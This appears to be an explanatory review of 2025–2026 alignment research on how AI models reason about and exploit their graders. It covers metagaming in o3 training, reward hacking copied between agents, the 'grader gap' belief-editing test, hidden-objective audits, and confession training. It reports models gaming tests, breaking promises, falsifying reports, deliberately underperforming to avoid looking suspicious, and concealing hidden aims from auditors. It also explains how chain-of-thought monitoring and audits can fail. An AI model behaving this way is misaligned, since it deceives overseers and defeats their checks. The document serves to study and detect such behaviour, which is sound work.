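In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported on OpenAI's alignment research blog that metagaming increased during part of o3's training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included none. This share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks, but metagaming more broadly increased on both kinds of task. The model reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work, and whether another language model would judge how believable its answer was. It sometimes searched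 its environment for a grader. It also began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking it.

In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, which suggests that the model was not simply thinking for longer. In another, the model was told that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and its reasoning about evaluation increased during training. There was no significant increase when the rule was reversed so that a low score would block deployment.

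More reasoning about graders did not always mean more misconduct. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, it considered more forms of oversight as training went on but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare across the training tasks in this period.

The figures for metagaming, or reasoning about oversight, count only what the model wrote down. In a test about falsifying records, safety training cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or to leave its reasoning about oversight unwritten, and the researchers could not yet tell which. In another test, where the model could underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period. An experiment that gives a model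 different beliefs about its grader and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly provides stronger evidence than written reasoning.

Critics also object to defining metagaming by what lies outside the task as presented, because that depends on what the task's author intended, which the model can only infer from the text. An author who plans to grade the work may well want the model to think about what a good answer is. To find out whether it should consider the grader, the model has to think about the task's author, which may itself count as metagaming. One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's own examples is a question about whether a piece of text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", which a model can hardly answer without thinking about oversight.

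The objection makes single cases hard to classify, but it weakens the evidence for the trend less, because the researchers applied the same measures to the same tests at different stages of training. The objection also shows why metagaming is poor evidence of exploitation, since an AI that wants to correct a supervisor's mistake also has to start by asking what the supervisor wants and how they will judge.

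Some of the same critics point to habits that training seems to have left in current models, such as stock phrases that a model keeps using after a user has asked it to stop. A model that was working out how to please that user would drop them. This evidence is anecdotal, but the behavior resembles that of the AI that keeps adding graphs after the reviewer has stopped trusting them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

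Agents may also learn from one another to exploit a grader. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted later cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

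Part of the cheating looks like imitation, because a teammate's cheat shows how to pass a test that correct code cannot pass. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. An agent that cared only about the reviewer's approval would have had little reason to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where the record did not label any work as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

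Imitation cannot explain the whole effect, though. Vaid gave some agents an empty record, so they had nothing to copy. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams whose instructions omitted that sentence, only 4 out of 68 did. The record's information about the supervisor also mattered. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying of the same cheat from 96% to 68%.

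One of Vaid's explanations is that acceptance works as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. This would be a belief about what the supervisor allows, whereas exploiting a blind spot requires a belief that the supervisor will fail to notice. The sentence about visible tests could have suggested either belief. A note acknowledging that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna. This result is also ambiguous, because the note may have removed agents' hope of fooling anyone or reassured them that nobody would blame them for failing.

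Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It had evidently recognised the supervisor's error, and it used that knowledge to help correct it.

Researchers could test whether agents cheat only by imitation or also use beliefs about the supervisor. They could show every agent a cheat that one reviewer had accepted, then tell half of the agents that a stricter reviewer will judge their own work. If agents only imitate, both halves should cheat equally often.

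### What a test of supervisor modelling would need

A direct test would measure whether an AI can identify the mistakes that a particular supervisor will make. Suppose each program contains four known faults, the reviewer will miss exactly one, and the AI can send the reviewer one warning. The researchers choose each reviewer's blind spot at random, so an AI that ignores the reviewer will warn about the missed fault 25% of the time, whatever habits it learned in training. About 160 programs would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 35% success rate from guessing.

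As in Moore and colleagues' game, one version of the experiment would describe the reviewer's blind spot, and another would leave the AI to discover it by asking questions or reading earlier reviews. An AI that succeeded only in the first version could use a description of its supervisor but not form one itself. The researchers would have to withhold scores until the end, because feedback after each warning would let the AI find the blind spot by trial and error. They should also ask the AI separately which fault the reviewer will miss, since Gu and colleagues found that models can state what someone knows and then fail to use that information.

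The test would also have to distinguish predicting verdicts from understanding them. Suppose two reviewers approve the same faulty program. One overlooked the fault, while the other saw it and correctly judged it harmless in this case. An AI that only predicts verdicts will treat the two reviewers alike, but one that represents what each reviewer believes will warn only the reviewer who overlooked the fault.

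## Can a test show which use a model is making?

Ordinary behavioural tests will usually not show whether a model uses its knowledge of a supervisor's mistakes for correction or for exploitation. A model that serves the grader and one that serves the user behave alike wherever the grader rewards the right thing, like the two reporters in the vault example. Developers could compare the two models on tasks the grader misjudges, but if developers knew which tasks those were, they would probably have fixed the grader already.

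### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is sometimes revealing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for an odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model decided to ignore the request and please the grader. The paper also describes how a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

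However, a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) wrote about the grader in 30–32% of responses but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including cases where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

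Tests described in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) suggest that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Part of the reason, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), is that better pretraining helps models solve problems without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The researchers call these imperfect indicators, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

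### Changing what the model believes

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model serves its grader by changing the model's beliefs about the grader and observing its behaviour. A model that serves its grader should behave differently when those beliefs change, so the test does not depend on the model's own account.

Simply stating the grader's wishes in the prompt works badly, because models often suspect they are being tested. One model reasoned that graders would reward it for siding with users, so it would have looked loyal to users while trying to please the grader.

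The researchers instead trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented false claims about the grader as fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so they gave the model no behaviour to imitate.

Changing one of a model's beliefs is not enough to show which use it is making, because the model may change other beliefs in response. For example, Python programmers can build a list in one line, with a "comprehension", or add the items one at a time, with a loop. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers comprehensions and starts to write more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. This problem ruined an early version of the test. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured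 comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and began to use comprehensions.

The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

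grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops − share of comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops

The table shows the gap for three models, with invented numbers.

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
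| Follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 |

A percentage that is already close to 0 or 100 has little room to move, so the researchers often report the gap in log-odds. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 59% is 0.36, while a rise from 90% to 99% is 2.4.

### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style, including comprehensions and loops. The parties with opposing preferences were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, and the researchers tested every pair. For this, they retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

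On average, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whichever party opposed it. Their preferences among the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority. The increase was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less certain on some longer tasks.

Better memory could produce the same pattern. A model that had always leaned slightly towards the grader would show a larger gap once it retained more of the text it was given. The researchers examined this and several other explanations, and found none that adequately accounted for the rise.

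A preference for one coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the work. The researchers gave one copy of each checkpoint documents in which the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and gave the other copy documents in which those roles were swapped.

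| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that served the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

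The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so its behaviour changed mainly when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. A developer who tested it when it expected a reward for honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, and might have concluded that it valued honesty.

### Checks on models with known aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models whose loyalties they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For example, the model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when the grader was set against users.

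On the three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than their method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. That training still moved the gap towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that developers can trust a change in the gap more than its absolute size.

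The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat at programming by editing the files that test their code. They measured how far each model favoured the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops, averaged over the three opposing parties. This gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that the training had a deeper effect on gpt-oss-120b.

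The invented documents never mentioned editing test files. If the model had learned only a habit of editing them, whether graders like comprehensions should not have affected its behavior. The larger gap suggests that training a model to cheat in one way can make it more responsive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues think developers could use a sudden rise in the gap during training as an early warning that something is wrong with their rewards.

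### What the grader gap leaves open

A large gap is easier to interpret than a small one. If a new model shows no gap, it may not care about its grader, or the false beliefs may not have taken hold. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and in complex tasks the models often failed to recall what they had read. More capable models might also notice that someone has altered their beliefs and then hide their preferences.

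Even a large gap may not mean that the model deliberately chose between two parties. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader wanted single quotation marks but not that the leadership wanted double ones. A model that recalls only the grader's wishes might follow them because it assumes everyone shares them, and the contrast was meant to remove that confusion. In another published example, about promise-breaking, the model did recall both sets of wishes and chose the grader's.

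The rise also comes from a single training run, in versions of o3 without safety training, so it does not show how the released model behaved. And the gap cannot show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or pleases graders to protect some other goal.

The main limitation for telling correction from exploitation is that the documents describe what a grader wants, not where it goes wrong. Researchers could adapt the method to blind spots by having one copy of a model learn that its reviewers overlook faults in file-saving, and the other that they always catch them. Both would learn that users care about such faults. Suppose the copy that believes reviewers catch these faults warns about 60% of them. If the other copy warns about 80%, the model is using its knowledge to correct its reviewers' mistakes. If that copy warns about only 30%, the model is probably exploiting those mistakes.

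Such a test would need care, because documents about a grader's errors can help to teach exploitation as well as measure it.

### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used documents of this kind to build a model with a hidden aim. They trained a version of Claude on descriptions of 52 invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They then trained the model to exploit the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

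Four teams of researchers who didn't know the model's aim had to find out what was wrong with it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams could examine the model's weights (its internal numbers) and a sample of its training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed to discover the aim despite extensive efforts.

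In one technique, researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training had taught it to conceal its hidden aim when writing as the assistant, but not as the user, so it sometimes revealed the aim in the user's messages. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Some of these features were associated with the hidden aim and became active even in response to innocent questions.

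Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigator solved it 13% of the time, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When many investigators worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The most useful tools were those for examining the model's internal activity and for searching its training data by meaning.

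The training data contained documents that spelled out the biases, so an investigator who searched for the right topic could find them. If a model had learned its graders' blind spots from rewards alone, there would be no such documents to find. The audit shows that skilled people with full access can uncover a hidden aim, but the documents made part of their task easier than it would be in practice.

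### A better-kept secret

In December 2025 Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, so that others could study it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Following steps similar to the original ones, they trained it on the documents about biases, then trained it to prefer answers that exploited those biases, and finally trained it to resist questioning.

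The exploitation training left out five biases. The model had only read about these five in documents, yet it exploited them more after being trained to exploit the others. Because the biases were invented, it could not have known about them without the documents. This supports the concern behind filtering training data, that a description of a grader's errors can become useful to a model once it has learned from rewards to exploit other errors. When the model was instead trained only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the five biases less than before, although a flaw in how the researchers filtered their data may explain this.

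The new model revealed its secret less often than the original. Having the original write the user's next message revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely did so in 11.4%. Both techniques almost never worked on the new model. An AI questioner also failed, even when the researchers told the questioner what the secret was.

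Looking inside the model was more promising. A single feature became active when the model added unnecessary decimal places, recommended films, urged people to vote or exploited several other biases, and when it read the documents describing them. But in the original Llama the same feature was active for chemistry and other technical subjects, so it is not specific to exploitation. The researchers did not run a new audit with teams, and do not know whether an investigator unaware of the secret would have recognised what the feature meant.

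How a model acquires a hidden behaviour also affects how easily others can find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them and had an AI investigator examine each model. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With the best tool, which sampled the model's continuations of many different texts, it succeeded in 58.0%. These figures are generous, since the investigator could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

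Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Models that had learned from examples of the behaviour were harder to investigate, especially when they had been trained more strongly not to confess. The original audit and its replication both relied partly on documents to teach the behaviour, so they may overstate how well their techniques would work on a model that learned to exploit its graders in ordinary training.

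### Rewarding confessions

Developers could also train a model to report its own shortcuts. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this idea. After answering, the model writes a separate report listing what a good answer should have done and whether its own answer did so. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce any reward the model earned by cheating.

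The judge of the confession can also make mistakes, so the model might learn to fool it too. Barak and colleagues expect the model to learn to confess honestly instead, because that is easier. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task succeeds 10% of the time, while a trick fools the judge 50% of the time, so the trick earns the reward more often. A false report about the trick might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But an honest report can point to the exact line that contains the trick, which the judge can easily check, so it might earn the reward 90% of the time. Honest reports would then earn the reward more often than false ones, even though the judge is no harder to fool than before.

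OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length, and the judge became worse at noticing wrong counts during training. The same judge also scored the confessions, which became more accurate throughout training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

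As with AI critics, the incentive to report faults truthfully is weakest for the faults that are hardest to confirm. If the judge accepts a true report of a subtle fault 40% of the time and a denial 50% of the time, training will favour the denial.

In tests unlike its training tasks, the model was more likely after training to say plainly that it had misbehaved, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. Some critics suspect that it became more thorough rather than more honest, because even before training it confessed fairly well and showed no sign of deliberately leaving things out. To test honesty, researchers would need to start with a model that has something to hide.

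Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) came closer to such a test in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. When the researchers later gave these models hidden objectives in sabotage tasks and questioned them, the models were more likely to reveal those objectives, even under pressure to conceal them.

A different weakness appeared in an OpenAI test of whether models underperform on purpose, where the model did worse at confessing after training. It usually admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but in many borderline cases it did not say that it had done so to avoid a score that would block its deployment. From such a confession, developers can't tell whether the wrong answers were honest mistakes or deliberate exploitation. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer truthfully about the faults it is asked to check but not mention faults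 that nobody thought to ask about.

### False confessions

A model may also confess to something it has not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models about hidden traits that they had not been trained to have. Llama 3.3, the model used in both the replication and *AuditBench*, falsely confessed to four traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5–20% of its answers about them. Two Qwen models did so in 0–2.5%.

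This difference greatly affects how much evidence a confession provides. Suppose one model in ten has a certain hidden trait, and models with the trait confess to it 60% of the time. If models without the trait confess 20% of the time, a model that confesses has a 25% chance of having it. If models without the trait confess 2.5% of the time, the chance is 73%.

Models can make false confessions that are detailed and alarming. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports experiments in which one model learned from another model's output and then answered questions about its hidden aims. Confession rates varied greatly with the hidden behaviour and the wording of the question. A comparison model, whose teacher had no hidden behaviour, still described a specific plan to maximise user engagement and collect data, and the details depended largely on what the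 researchers had asked. Developers therefore need to ask the same questions of a similar model known to lack the behaviour before treating a confession as evidence.
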